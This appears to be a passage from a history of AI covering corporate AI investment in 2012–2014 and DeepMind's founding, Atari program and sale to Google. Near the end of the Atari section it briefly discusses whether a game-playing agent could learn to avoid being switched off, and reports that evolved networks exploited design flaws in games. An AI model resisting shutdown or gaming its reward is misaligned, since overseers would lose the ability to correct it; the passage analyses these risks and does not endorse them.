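Google hired Ray Kurzweil as a director of engineering at the end of 2012. His appointment is the easiest of these years to read as a sign of an AGI project, since he had spent decades predicting human-level machines. In the Japan Times' *Computers to top humans by 2029* (2014), Kurzweil says he had been discussing AI with Larry Page, who told him to "Do it here", with the independence of his own company and Google's resources.

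Kurzweil said that Google had instructed him only to help bring natural language understanding to the company. He wanted search to work from what a text means instead of from the words in it. The software would read everything on the web and every page of every book, then answer users' questions in conversation. Page had described the perfect search engine in much the same way in 2000. An early version would only be a better search engine, but a complete one would need something close to human-level understanding, so the job description alone doesn't show which of the two Google had hired him to build.

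Kurzweil also told the newspaper that his forecast was no longer radical and that he was "pretty much at the median" of AI experts. He expected that in 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that it would behave as intelligently as a human. The survey by Müller and Bostrom suggests that he was exaggerating, since its median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040.

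The article presents Google as assembling the greatest AI laboratory on Earth and lists Hinton's arrival as an event of that month, though he had joined almost a year earlier. The reporter grouped deals that Google had made one at a time over more than a year into one paragraph, which made them look like a single campaign.

The best-known result from Kurzweil's group was a much more modest system for suggesting short replies to emails. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), by Matthew Henderson, Rami Al-Rfou and colleagues including Kurzweil, describes the method. One network turns the incoming message into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each stored reply. The software offers the replies whose numbers best match the message's, so it can suggest "Sounds good, see you then" without any model of who is meeting whom.

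### Robots and a quantum computer

In December 2013 Google revealed that it had bought eight robotics companies in six months. Andy Rubin, who had created the Android phone system, ran the new robotics division. The smaller firms developed robot arms, grasping technology and computer vision, according to GovConWire's summary of a New York Times report. The eighth company, Boston Dynamics, was building humanoid robots for DARPA, the American military's research agency, under a $10.8 million contract. It had more than 80 engineers and scientists, according to Tobe (2013), in *Google makes 8 big robotic investments*.

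Chang (2013), in *Google Buys Boston Dynamics, Gets a Bunch of Scary Robots*, reported for ABC News that Google had disclosed neither the price of Boston Dynamics nor the purpose of the division. Page said only that it was "still very early days" and compared the project with Android, which had also started as a crazy idea. The Next Web's *Google acquires a company that makes walking, running robots* (2013) repeated speculation about robots for warehouses and logistics. Over a year later, Fortune's *5 things you need to know about the coolest company Google owns* (2015) still reported no plan, and by then Rubin had announced that he was leaving.

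This silence let people imagine the worst, and the robots were alarming to watch. One could run at 29 miles an hour and another could jump onto a roof. But running and balancing are narrow skills. Boston Dynamics' engineers largely designed the control programs by hand, from the physics of a moving body, and the machines depended much less on learning than Krizhevsky's network did. For the robots to do general work, Google would have had to connect them to systems that see, plan and understand instructions. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, wrote that AI was bound to be part of the robotics effort but that it was unclear whether DeepMind would be. Google later sold Boston Dynamics to the Japanese company SoftBank, before carrying out any plan it may have had in 2013 to put its learning systems into the robots. Boston Dynamics didn't announce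 that DeepMind would supply models for its humanoid until January 2026, according to Crowe (2026) in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*.

Google opened the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab with NASA, which hosted it at the Ames Research Center in California. The announcement, *Launching the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab* (Neven, 2013), gave the lab's aim as better machine learning, with medicine, climate models and more useful search as examples.

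The laboratory's first machine, made by the Canadian company D-Wave, was built for one kind of problem. Each of about 500 variables, s₁, s₂ and so on, must be either +1 or −1, and the task is to choose them so that this sum is as small as possible:

Σ aᵢsᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The numbers a and b define the problem. In machine learning, each variable could stand for a simple detector, with +1 for including it in a classifier and −1 for leaving it out. Then aᵢ measures how much detector i helps on its own, and bᵢⱼ penalises pairs that make the same mistakes. With 500 variables there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ combinations, too many to try. D-Wave hoped that quantum effects would find a good one faster than an ordinary computer could.

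Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, tested a D-Wave machine on random problems of this type and found no evidence that it scaled better than ordinary computers. In September 2014, John Martinis and his group at the University of California, Santa Barbara joined Google to build its own quantum processors, as Neven (2014) announced in *Hardware Initiative at Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab*. The laboratory was a speculative investment in a new kind of computer, and it contributed nothing to the deep learning results of these years.

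### Facebook's laboratory and DeepFace

Yann LeCun announced in December 2013 that he would direct a new AI laboratory at Facebook while keeping a part-time post at New York University. He said the laboratory's ambitious, long-term goal was to make major advances in artificial intelligence. Facebook chose to announce the laboratory at the NIPS conference. In a blog post surveying the hiring the following month, the machine-learning researcher Braun (2014) noted that Amazon had also set up a laboratory, with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore.

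LeCun wanted to do more than improve photo tagging, but he did not promise a machine as capable as a person, and he publicly attacked companies that did. Mark Zuckerberg talked about AI at length on Facebook's earnings call in January 2014, according to Adweek's *Mark Zuckerberg Lives Vicarious-ly With Investment In AI Company*.

The company's best-known result came that spring. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Yaniv Taigman had joined Facebook in 2012, when it bought his start-up, Face.com, so the work had probably begun before LeCun arrived. His co-author Marc'Aurelio Ranzato had worked on Google's cat network.

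The system works in three steps:

1. It finds 67 landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, fits a three-dimensional model to them, and uses the model to redraw the face as if it were looking straight at the camera.
2. A nine-layer network turns the redrawn face into a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. The software compares the lists from the two photographs and answers "same" if they are close enough.

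Facebook's researchers trained the network to name the person in each of 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 people. This taught the network to keep the details that distinguish one face from another and ignore lighting and expression. The list of numbers it produced for each face could therefore also be used for people outside the training set, such as those in the final test. Few university laboratories had a comparable collection, because the photographs came from Facebook's own users.

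On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test with 6,000 pairs of photographs, DeepFace was right 97.35 per cent of the time. People scored 97.53 per cent, a difference of about 11 pairs, when the photographs were cropped tightly around the face. When they saw the whole picture, with hair, clothes and background, they scored 99.2 per cent, or about 48 mistakes against DeepFace's 159. Human judges might also have recognised some of the people in the photographs, who were mostly celebrities.

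Facebook had nearly matched people at one visual task under restricted conditions. This had obvious product value because Facebook already suggested names for faces in users' photographs.

### Baidu

Baidu announced its Institute of Deep Learning in January 2013, a month after losing the auction for Hinton's company. Kai Yu, a computer vision specialist, ran the institute, which worked on speech, image search and predicting which advertisements people would click.

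In May 2014 Andrew Ng joined Baidu as chief scientist. He had led Google's cat experiment with Jeff Dean, so his move showed outsiders that a Chinese company could now attract the people behind Google's most famous AI result. Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on a laboratory in Silicon Valley. In interviews Ng described the commercial logic as a cycle in which a good product attracts users, their behaviour produces data, and the data makes the product better. He never presented the job as a way to build AGI.

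The first large result was a speech recogniser, described in *Deep Speech* (2014) by Hannun, Case and colleagues. It did without most of the components that the recognisers of 2011 had kept. Its network takes in the sound and, for each short slice of time, outputs a probability for every letter and for a blank. For the word "cat", the most probable sequence might be "c, c, blank, a, a, blank, t". Merging repeats and then deleting blanks gives "cat". Because many such sequences produce the same word, the training procedure adds up their probabilities and adjusts the weights to raise the total. Training therefore doesn't require labels for the sound in each slice, which Microsoft's 2011 network had needed an older recogniser to supply.

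Deep Speech had a word error rate of 16.0 per cent on a full set of test calls from the Switchboard collection, against 18.4 per cent for the best earlier system in the paper's comparison. Baidu's team trained it on much more speech than that system had used, so the design alone does not explain the gain. Deep Speech still used a language model to help choose between words that sound alike, but a team could now build a recogniser for another language with far less expert knowledge of that language. This mattered to Baidu, whose users speak Mandarin.

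### Microsoft's Project Adam

Microsoft had also lost the auction. In July 2014 it presented Project Adam, a system for training very large neural networks on ordinary servers, and said the goal was software that could visually recognise any object. At the demonstration, Adam distinguished between two breeds of corgi.

In *Project Adam*, Chilimbi, Suzue and colleagues (2014) tested their system on the ImageNet collection of about 22,000 categories on which Google had set the record two years before.

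| | Google, 2012 | Project Adam, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Right category on the first guess | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Machines | 2,000 | 62 |
| Training time | one week | ten days |
| Machine-days | 14,000 | 620 |

Adam nearly doubled the accuracy with less than a twentieth of the machine time. Like DistBelief, it used parameter servers, and much of the saving came from sending them less data.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units has about 16.8 million weights. In DistBelief, a machine calculated a correction for every weight and sent all 16.8 million. But, as in the junk-mail filter, the correction to each weight is the unit's error multiplied by the weight's input. Adam's machines therefore sent the 4,096 inputs and 4,096 errors for each image, and the servers did the multiplication. For 100 images, they sent 819,200 numbers, about a twentieth as many as DistBelief.

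Chilimbi and his colleagues also found that letting machines overwrite one another's corrections seemed to improve accuracy, whereas Google's engineers had only hoped that out-of-date corrections would do no harm. Chilimbi's team suspected that the noise from overwriting kept the network from fitting its training photographs too closely, much as dropout does.

The comparison makes Adam's engineering look somewhat better than it was. Microsoft used a convolutional network like Krizhevsky's, which Google had not done in 2012, so part of the improvement came from the Toronto design, which would have helped any system. Adam was still wrong seven times out of ten. It was a faster way to train a classifier and had no memory, goals or ability to act.

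### IBM's Watson business and TrueNorth

IBM's largest commitment was to Watson, a system that did not use deep learning. In January 2014 the company created the Watson Group, a business unit with a planned staff of about 2,000, a headquarters in New York and an investment of more than $1 billion. The unit was to sell question-answering software to hospitals, banks and other organisations. The software was meant to help with particular jobs, such as finding treatments in the medical literature for a doctor to consider, although IBM's name for it, "cognitive computing", sounded like a claim about thinking.

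Dharmendra Modha, who had led the cat-scale simulation, worked on hardware. In August 2014 his team described a chip called TrueNorth in *Science*. According to Merolla, Arthur and colleagues, it has one million artificial neurons and 256 million connections, and it used 63 milliwatts, less than a small torch bulb, while identifying people and vehicles in a video.

The chip saves power in two ways. Each of its 4,096 cores stores its connections next to its 256 neurons, which avoids the constant traffic between memory and processor that uses much of an ordinary computer's energy. The neurons also send signals only when their total input passes a threshold, so parts of the chip where no neurons are firing stay almost idle.

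The cat-scale simulation had about 35,000 times as many connections as TrueNorth, but the chip did something useful. It couldn't learn, so programmers trained a network on a conventional computer and copied the connections over. LeCun argued at the time that IBM had built the wrong kind of neuron, because networks of such neurons had never come close to the best results on any task of interest. IBM's researchers weakened that objection in 2016 by running convolutional networks on TrueNorth with accuracy near the best on several tests, though they had adapted the chip to deep learning to do so. The chip's resemblance to the brain explains its low power use but not its ability to recognise things.

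### Vicarious

Unlike the large companies, Vicarious said openly that it wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded the company in 2010. George had earlier helped to found Numenta, which also took ideas from the brain. Phoenix and George wanted to reproduce in software the functions of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, movement, language and mathematics. Phoenix told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that The Washington Times (2014) repeated, that the result would be a computer that "thinks like a person", except that it wouldn't have to eat or sleep. He told ZME Science that the company was building one unified system that would "eventually be generally intelligent like a human". On its website, Vicarious called AGI "the finish line" and set out a roadmap from industrial robots to human-level AI.

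Vicarious announced its first public result in October 2013, saying that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from programs, up to 90 per cent of the time. Security specialists consider a CAPTCHA scheme broken if a program can solve 1 per cent, because a program can try thousands of times. Vicarious released a video and described the software as a step towards human-like perception, but did not publish the method.

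LeCun objected within days. He warned that inflated claims had damaged AI several times before, and advised people to ask anyone who claimed to be solving AGI for their error rates on standard tests such as ImageNet. Two months later he was running Facebook's laboratory, so he had an interest in the contest for talent and attention. His objection was still valid, because a reader of the announcement could not tell whether the software understood shapes in a new way or had learned from many examples of letters.

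Google showed that same winter that the second explanation was possible. Ian Goodfellow and four colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read house numbers for Google's maps. They reported in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery* that the same kind of network, trained on CAPTCHAs and without any theory of the neocortex, read the hardest category of Google's own puzzles with 99.8 per cent accuracy.

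Vicarious still raised $40 million in March 2014 from backers including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher. The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014) called the company secretive in its headline, and VCPost's *Mark Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher invest $40M in stealthy AI startup Vicarious* (2014) noted that the technology was still learning to recognise objects. Fortune (2015) put the total raised at $70 million. In the same article, Phoenix spoke of robots that could treat Ebola patients or build on Mars, scenarios that the magazine said were far off and might never come about.

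The list of backers is weaker evidence than it looks. Facebook described Zuckerberg's stake as a personal investment, and Musk said later in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. Rich people also buy small stakes in many unlikely ventures. An investor who put the chance of success at 1 per cent might still take part if the possible return were large enough.

Vicarious published its method four years after the announcement. *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency and breaks text-based CAPTCHAs* (George, Lehrach and colleagues, 2017) describes what it calls a recursive cortical network. The network treats an object's outline separately from its surface, since people recognise a letter whether it is solid, striped or hollow. It combines small pieces of contour into corners and curves, and combines these into letters. Links between neighbouring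 pieces keep an outline continuous when it bends. A first pass suggests which letters might be present. A second pass works backwards from those guesses to check whether together they account for the marks in the image, which lets the program separate overlapping letters.

The network solved 66.6 per cent of Google's CAPTCHAs and about 57 per cent of Yahoo's and PayPal's. Those figures are lower than the "up to 90 per cent" reported in 2013, although the puzzles may have differed. Vicarious now had the error rates LeCun had asked for, and they were respectable. The more interesting result was a real advance in learning from few examples. The network needed only a few clean examples of each character, while the convolutional network used for comparison in the paper needed a training set about 50,000 times larger.

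It was still a program for recognising shapes, and after seven years of work on the neocortex the company had nothing comparable for language or mathematics. By then it had turned to industrial robots. Alphabet, Google's parent, bought the company in 2022 to add it to its own robotics subsidiary, Intrinsic.

### Two explanations for the spending

The table sets each company's stated aim beside what its researchers published.

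| Company | Date | Event | Stated aim | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2012 to March 2013 | Buys Hinton's company for $44 million | Speech, vision and language | Neural translation, BLEU 34.8 (2014) |
| Google | December 2012 | Hires Kurzweil | Natural language understanding | Suggested email replies (2017) |
| Google | 2013 | Buys eight robotics companies | Not disclosed | Mainly videos of the robots |
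| Google and NASA | May 2013 | Open quantum AI laboratory | Better machine learning and search | No speed-up found in tests of a D-Wave machine (2014) |
| Baidu | January 2013, May 2014 | Opens institute, then hires Ng | Speech, images and advertising | Deep Speech, 16.0% word errors (2014) |
| Facebook | December 2013 | Opens laboratory under LeCun | Major advances in AI | DeepFace, 97.35% on face pairs (2014) |
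| IBM | January 2014 | Creates Watson Group | Question answering for business | Chiefly products, not benchmark results |
| Microsoft | July 2014 | Presents Project Adam | Recognising any object | 29.8% on 22,000 categories (2014) |
| IBM | August 2014 | Presents TrueNorth | Low-power, brain-inspired chips | Chip with a million neurons (2014) |
| Vicarious | October 2013, March 2014 | CAPTCHA claim, then $40 million round | Human-level AI | 66.6% of Google's CAPTCHAs (2017) |

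Most industry analysts thought the companies were buying talent to improve their products. Those whom Kopytoff interviewed about the DeepMind purchase expected it to improve search results, the relevance of advertisements, photo tagging and voice recognition. One of them, Jan Dawson, said it was "all about staying ahead of the competition". Even small product improvements could justify such purchases. Google's revenue in 2013 was roughly $60 billion, so a lasting increase of 0.1 per cent would have paid for Hinton's company in a year. Buying the company also kept Hinton away from Microsoft and Baidu.

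Dawson himself admitted that nobody would be able to point to a product and attribute it to AI, which is a weakness in this explanation. If any purchase might help some product at some time, the explanation is hard to refute. Stronger support comes from companies whose leaders showed no interest in AGI. Baidu and Microsoft bid for the same three people as Google, and Amazon also opened a laboratory. These companies evidently had enough reason to do so without wanting a general machine.

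The evidence that Google was preparing for AGI comes more from its leaders than from its laboratories. Page had been calling search a form of AI for over a decade, and he personally recruited Kurzweil, who expected human-level machines by 2029. By early 2014 Google also had strong work on vision, speech, language and robots, but nobody outside the company saw any sign that it was combining them. Rubin led the work on robots, Dean led the work on neural networks, and Kurzweil's group worked on text.

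The two explanations are compatible. If Page believed that the perfect search engine would be a general intelligence, he did not need to choose between hiring for search and hiring for AGI. His engineers could spend their careers reducing error rates without sharing that belief. A company's motive matters less to the argument about risk than one might expect, because a company that only wants better dictation still pays for research that may help someone else build a general machine.

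The product explanation fits DeepMind worst. The company was about four years old and had no commercial product when Google bought it, and its founders had said from the start that they wanted to build general intelligence.

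## DeepMind from its founding to its sale to Google, 2010 to January 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in September 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. When Google bought it in January 2014, DeepMind had a one-page website and a program that could learn to play Atari video games. According to press reports, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, and journalists began to ask what the founders feared.

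### The founders and their investors

Hassabis had ranked second in the world at chess among players under 14 and had designed computer games before he turned to neuroscience. The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, published in August 2010, reports that he decided in 2005 to move from the narrow AI in his games to AGI. He took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience because he thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He wanted to use the brain's algorithms without copying the details of how nerve cells carry them out. Dharmendra Modha and Henry Markram had done roughly the opposite, simulating the cells without knowing the algorithms.

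He presented the plan on 14 August at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The forum post *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists his talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Legg spoke at the same event about measuring intelligence. A month before the company existed, anyone could watch the videos and learn what the two men wanted to build.

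Peter Thiel was the first major investor. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis had prepared for a year and used chess, which Thiel loved, to start a conversation. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time).

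Thiel liked the investment partly because few other people would have made it, according to *Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. By late 2012 he had stopped funding the company because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description of AI in 2012, but it makes more sense given that four companies bid for Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students around the same time.

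Jaan Tallinn also invested, as did Horizons Ventures, which handles technology investments for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Tallinn and Thiel both backed the Singularity Institute, which had also given Legg a prize. Some of the people most worried about AGI therefore helped start one of the first well-funded companies to try to build it. Tallinn had a plausible reason to invest, since a stake in DeepMind gave him a way to discuss the danger with its founders.

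Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind after meeting Hassabis in about 2012 at a conference held by Thiel's fund. Over lunch at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, Musk said that he wanted to settle Mars to protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk hadn't considered that. Metz and colleagues write that he invested to be closer to the technology.

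The founders believed they were well placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman told the newspaper he saw no contradiction in this, since the aim was to get the benefits of the technology and "mitigate the downsides". Any developer who thinks he is more careful than his rivals can make the same argument, and if several do, they end up racing one another. Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers in one team, something like the Manhattan Project.

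### What outsiders could find out

DeepMind's website disclosed very little. It described "a cutting edge artificial intelligence company" that combined machine learning with neuroscience to build "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" (AFP, 2014), and it listed simulations, e-commerce and games as applications. "General-purpose" might suggest AGI to a reader who knew Legg's thesis, but an investor in online shops could take it to mean software that different shops could use.

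Specialists knew more about DeepMind than reporters did. Slashdot quoted a 2012 remark by Larry Wasserman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, that the start-up was trying to build "a system that thinks". Reporters who first covered the company when Google bought it gave different founding years. Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014), a wire report, gives 2012, and Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* gives 2011.

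### How the Atari program learned

DeepMind's researchers presented their first widely noticed result in December 2013, at a workshop of the conference where Facebook announced its laboratory. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. The researchers did not give the network the games' rules, a list of the objects on the screen or access to the console's memory.

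Programs had learned games by trial and error before. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon, which used a small neural network to judge positions, reached a superhuman level at backgammon by playing against itself. The same approach worked less well for chess and Go, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice make a program explore many different positions. Theorists had also shown that a network trained this way could diverge, with its estimates getting steadily worse instead of settling. Most of the field went back to simpler methods using hand-designed features.

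The Atari program repeats one cycle throughout its training:

1. It converts the last four frames to greyscale, shrinks and crops them to 84 by 84 pixels, and feeds them to the network. A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, but four in a row do.
2. The network outputs a number called a Q-value for each joystick action that the game allows.
3. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one.
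4. It stores the frames, the action, the change in score and the frames that followed.
5. It draws 32 of these stored experiences at random and adjusts the network's weights to make the Q-values for them more accurate.

At first every action is random. The share of random actions falls to a tenth over the first million frames and stays there, so that the program keeps trying actions it currently rates as poor.

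A Q-value estimates how much reward the program will collect if it takes a certain action now and then plays as well as possible. Later rewards count for less. If γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1, then a reward is worth γ times as much one step later, γ² times as much two steps later, and so on. Nobody can tell the program the correct Q-value, as a person can label a message as junk, so it has to construct a target from its own experience:

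target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next position)

In *Breakout*, for example, the player steers a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the program moves left, the ball knocks out a brick, and the reward is 1. With a discount of 0.99 and a highest Q-value of 10 in the next position, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. The network's estimate for moving left was 9, which is 1.9 too low, so training adjusts the weights to raise it. If one adjustment removes a tenth of the error, the new estimate is 9.19. When the program later draws the move before this one, that move's target will include the higher estimate. In this way, credit for the brick passes back, one step at a time, to the moves that made it possible.

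If the game had ended at that point, there would be no next position and the target would be only 1. The same adjustment would then lower the estimate from 9 to 8.2.

In the *Breakout* example, 9.9 of the target's 10.9 points come from the network's own estimate, which may be wrong. This is why such training can diverge. Mnih and his colleagues had no proof that theirs wouldn't, but they saw no divergence in any of the seven games.

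Much of the reason was step 5, which they call experience replay. Consecutive frames of a game are almost identical, so a network that trains on them in order learns nearly the same thing repeatedly. The training data also depends on how the program currently plays. If it mostly moves left, nearly all its new experience comes from the left of the screen, and a small change in the weights could shift that experience to the right. Drawing at random from the last million frames mixes old and new situations and lets the program learn from each experience many times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about the later version of the system, reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team turned replay off.

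The 2013 paper credits replay to a 1993 robotics thesis and doesn't mention the brain, so the idea may not have come from Hassabis's blueprint. DeepMind's researchers have, however, compared replay to the way the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, repeats recent activity during rest.

The network was small, with two convolutional layers, a layer of 256 units and between 4 and 18 outputs, or about 680,000 weights in total. That was roughly a ninetieth as many as Alex Krizhevsky's ImageNet network had. Four of the seven authors had trained with the best-known advocates of neural networks: Volodymyr Mnih with Hinton, Koray Kavukcuoglu with Yann LeCun, and Daan Wierstra and Alex Graves at the Swiss institute where Jürgen Schmidhuber worked and Legg had studied.

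### What the program played well and badly

Mnih and his colleagues used the same design and settings for all seven games, with one exception. The program normally chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it on the frames in between. In *Space Invaders*, the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth frame, so the program chose on every third frame instead.

The table compares average scores with those of earlier learning methods and an expert human player. The human's score is the median after about two hours of play at each game. The last column uses a scale from the later study, on which random play is 0 per cent and the human is 100 per cent.

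| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning method | DeepMind's program | Human expert | Program on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| *Pong* | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| *Enduro* | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| *Beam Rider* | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| *Space Invaders* | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| *Q\*bert* | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
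| *Seaquest* | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The program beat the earlier learning methods at every game, even though the designers of those methods had removed the background from the picture and treated each colour separately, which on the Atari comes close to labelling the objects. Mnih and colleagues claim the record in only six games because another team, which evolved its networks instead of training them, had a higher best score at *Space Invaders*.

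The program also beat the human at three games, though it had practised far more, training on ten million frames per game, or at least 46 hours of play. The paper's claim that it came close to human performance at *Beam Rider* is generous, since it reached 53 per cent of the human's score.

The program did best at games that reward quick reactions, such as *Pong* and *Breakout*, where a good move usually pays off within a few seconds. The researchers attributed its poor results at *Q\*bert*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders* to the need for long-term strategies. The discount made these harder to learn, because the program chose about 15 actions a second, and with a discount of 0.99 a reward 30 seconds away counted for only about 1 per cent of its value. To make the same settings work across games, the researchers also counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 during training, so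 an enemy worth 200 points counted the same as one worth 10.

In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the network's highest Q-value jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked just before a torpedo hit the enemy, and fell back afterwards. The network had learned to make useful predictions about the next second or two, but its score was still only 6 per cent of the way from random play to the human player's.

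In February 2015, a year after the sale, the team published a larger study of 49 games in *Nature*. They made training more stable by computing the targets with an older copy of the network, which they replaced only at intervals, and they trained the program for about 38 days of playing time per game. It scored more than 75 per cent on the human scale, this time set by a professional games tester, in 29 of the 49 games. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points.

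Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, trace such failures to sparse rewards. A program that explores by acting at random learns nothing until it happens to score. If only one of 18 actions were right at each of 20 steps, random play would succeed about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Hosu and Rebedea got better results on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, another of the hardest games, by starting the program from points that human players had already reached. This gave the program information that the original did not have. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

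### How general the Atari program was

Mnih and his colleagues wrote that their goal was "a single neural network agent" that could learn as many of the games as possible. They used the same design for every game, but trained a separate network for each one, starting from random weights. This gave them seven networks for the first seven games and 49 for the 49 games of the later study. The network that beat the expert at *Breakout* couldn't play *Pong*, although both games involve moving a paddle to hit a ball and a person who knows one has a head start at the other.

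Whether this was progress towards AGI depends on whether the claim is about the learning method or the trained networks. The method was unusually general, because nobody at DeepMind had to work out what matters in *Enduro*, a car-racing game, before the program could learn it. Google Research could fairly present the later system as a general-purpose learner, although each trained network was as narrow as Deep Blue.

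In 2011, Legg had named a stricter sign of approaching AGI, which also required the machine to transfer its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind had reported no such transfer by December 2013.

The Atari player matters for the argument about danger because it was an agent in Karnofsky's sense. It carried out its own choices without anyone approving each move. Its training even included a faint version of Steve Omohundro's reason why a chess robot would avoid being switched off, since a move that ended the game cut off all later reward, which lowered that move's Q-value. But the network learned only from the game, and no event on the screen corresponded to somebody switching off the computer, so it could not learn to avoid that.

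The evolved networks were a better warning, because their designers wanted skilful play but rewarded only points. Mnih and his colleagues note that some of these networks, after training repeatedly on exactly the same sequence of events, exploited design flaws in the games.

### The sale

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. The auction of Hinton's company in December 2012 changed his mind. DeepMind took part but dropped out quickly, and Hassabis concluded that a start-up couldn't pay such prices for researchers. He had also lost Thiel's support and disliked spending his time raising money.

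Reports conflict on which company first tried to buy DeepMind. The Guardian, citing Forbes, reported that Facebook tried and failed in December 2012. Daily Research News, also citing Forbes, reported a failed attempt in 2012 but named Google as the bidder. Three people told the New York Times in 2023 that both companies were pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012, so each report may be partly right.

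Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did. Hassabis has confirmed that he turned down a higher offer, according to Fortune. Metz and colleagues report that the founders insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg would not agree to these conditions. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis concluded after talking to Zuckerberg that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both accounts may be true, since a buyer who thinks of AI as one promising product among several has little reason to accept an oversight board for it.

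Larry Page already thought AI was important. He wanted to buy DeepMind after seeing its program play Atari games, and Musk may have drawn his attention to the company by boasting about his own investment in it. The technology news site Re/code, which broke the story on 26 January, reported that Page "led the deal himself" (quoted in Payne 2014, *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*). Hassabis told Page that DeepMind might prove to be Google's most important acquisition ever. According to the review of Mallaby's book, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk made a late bid but could not easily match that promise.

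Re/code put the price of DeepMind at $400 million without naming its source. On the same day, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014), published by the news site The Information, put it at more than $500 million, citing two people familiar with the deal. The Guardian gave £400 million, or about $650 million, and Metz and colleagues later reported an offer of $650 million. The most likely figure is $650 million. Since one early report gave $400 million and another £400 million, someone may have confused the currencies.

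Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, which had about 75 employees by The Information's count, or nearly $9 million per employee. Re/code's sources called the deal largely a purchase of talent, which is how most analysts explained the hiring of these years. But Google could have hired specialists in image recognition or speech without agreeing to conditions about AGI. The conditions suggest that Page either shared the founders' expectations to some extent or thought the promise would require little of Google.

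Search Engine Land's *DeepMind Buy Another Google “Moonshot” Of Sorts* reported that the new employees would work closely with Jeff Dean's team and, though not exclusively, with Google's search group. This looked like confirmation to readers who thought the purchase was about products. It also fitted Page's old view that a perfect search engine would be an artificial intelligence.

### The ethics board

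Efrati reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board "to ensure the artificial intelligence technology isn't abused". Other press reports added little more than that DeepMind had pushed for the board and that it would make rules for how Google could use the technology. Google's spokeswoman confirmed the purchase to AFP but declined to say more. The public did not learn who would sit on the board, how often it would meet, or whether it could stop anything.

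In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (February 2014), the ethicists Patrick Lin and Evan Selinger asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on an ethics board. They considered possibilities ranging from a robot army, now that Google owned Boston Dynamics, to a slightly better search engine, and admitted that some of this might be gossip filling in for missing information. They couldn't tell whether the board was an ordinary precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction.

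Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* quotes Lin telling Re/code that such a board "should merely raise the potential issues" that software designers might overlook. That role is much weaker than the independent oversight of AGI that the founders had reportedly demanded. An advisory board can tell engineers that a product invades privacy, but stopping a company from building a machine its owners want requires the power to forbid it and a way to enforce the ban.

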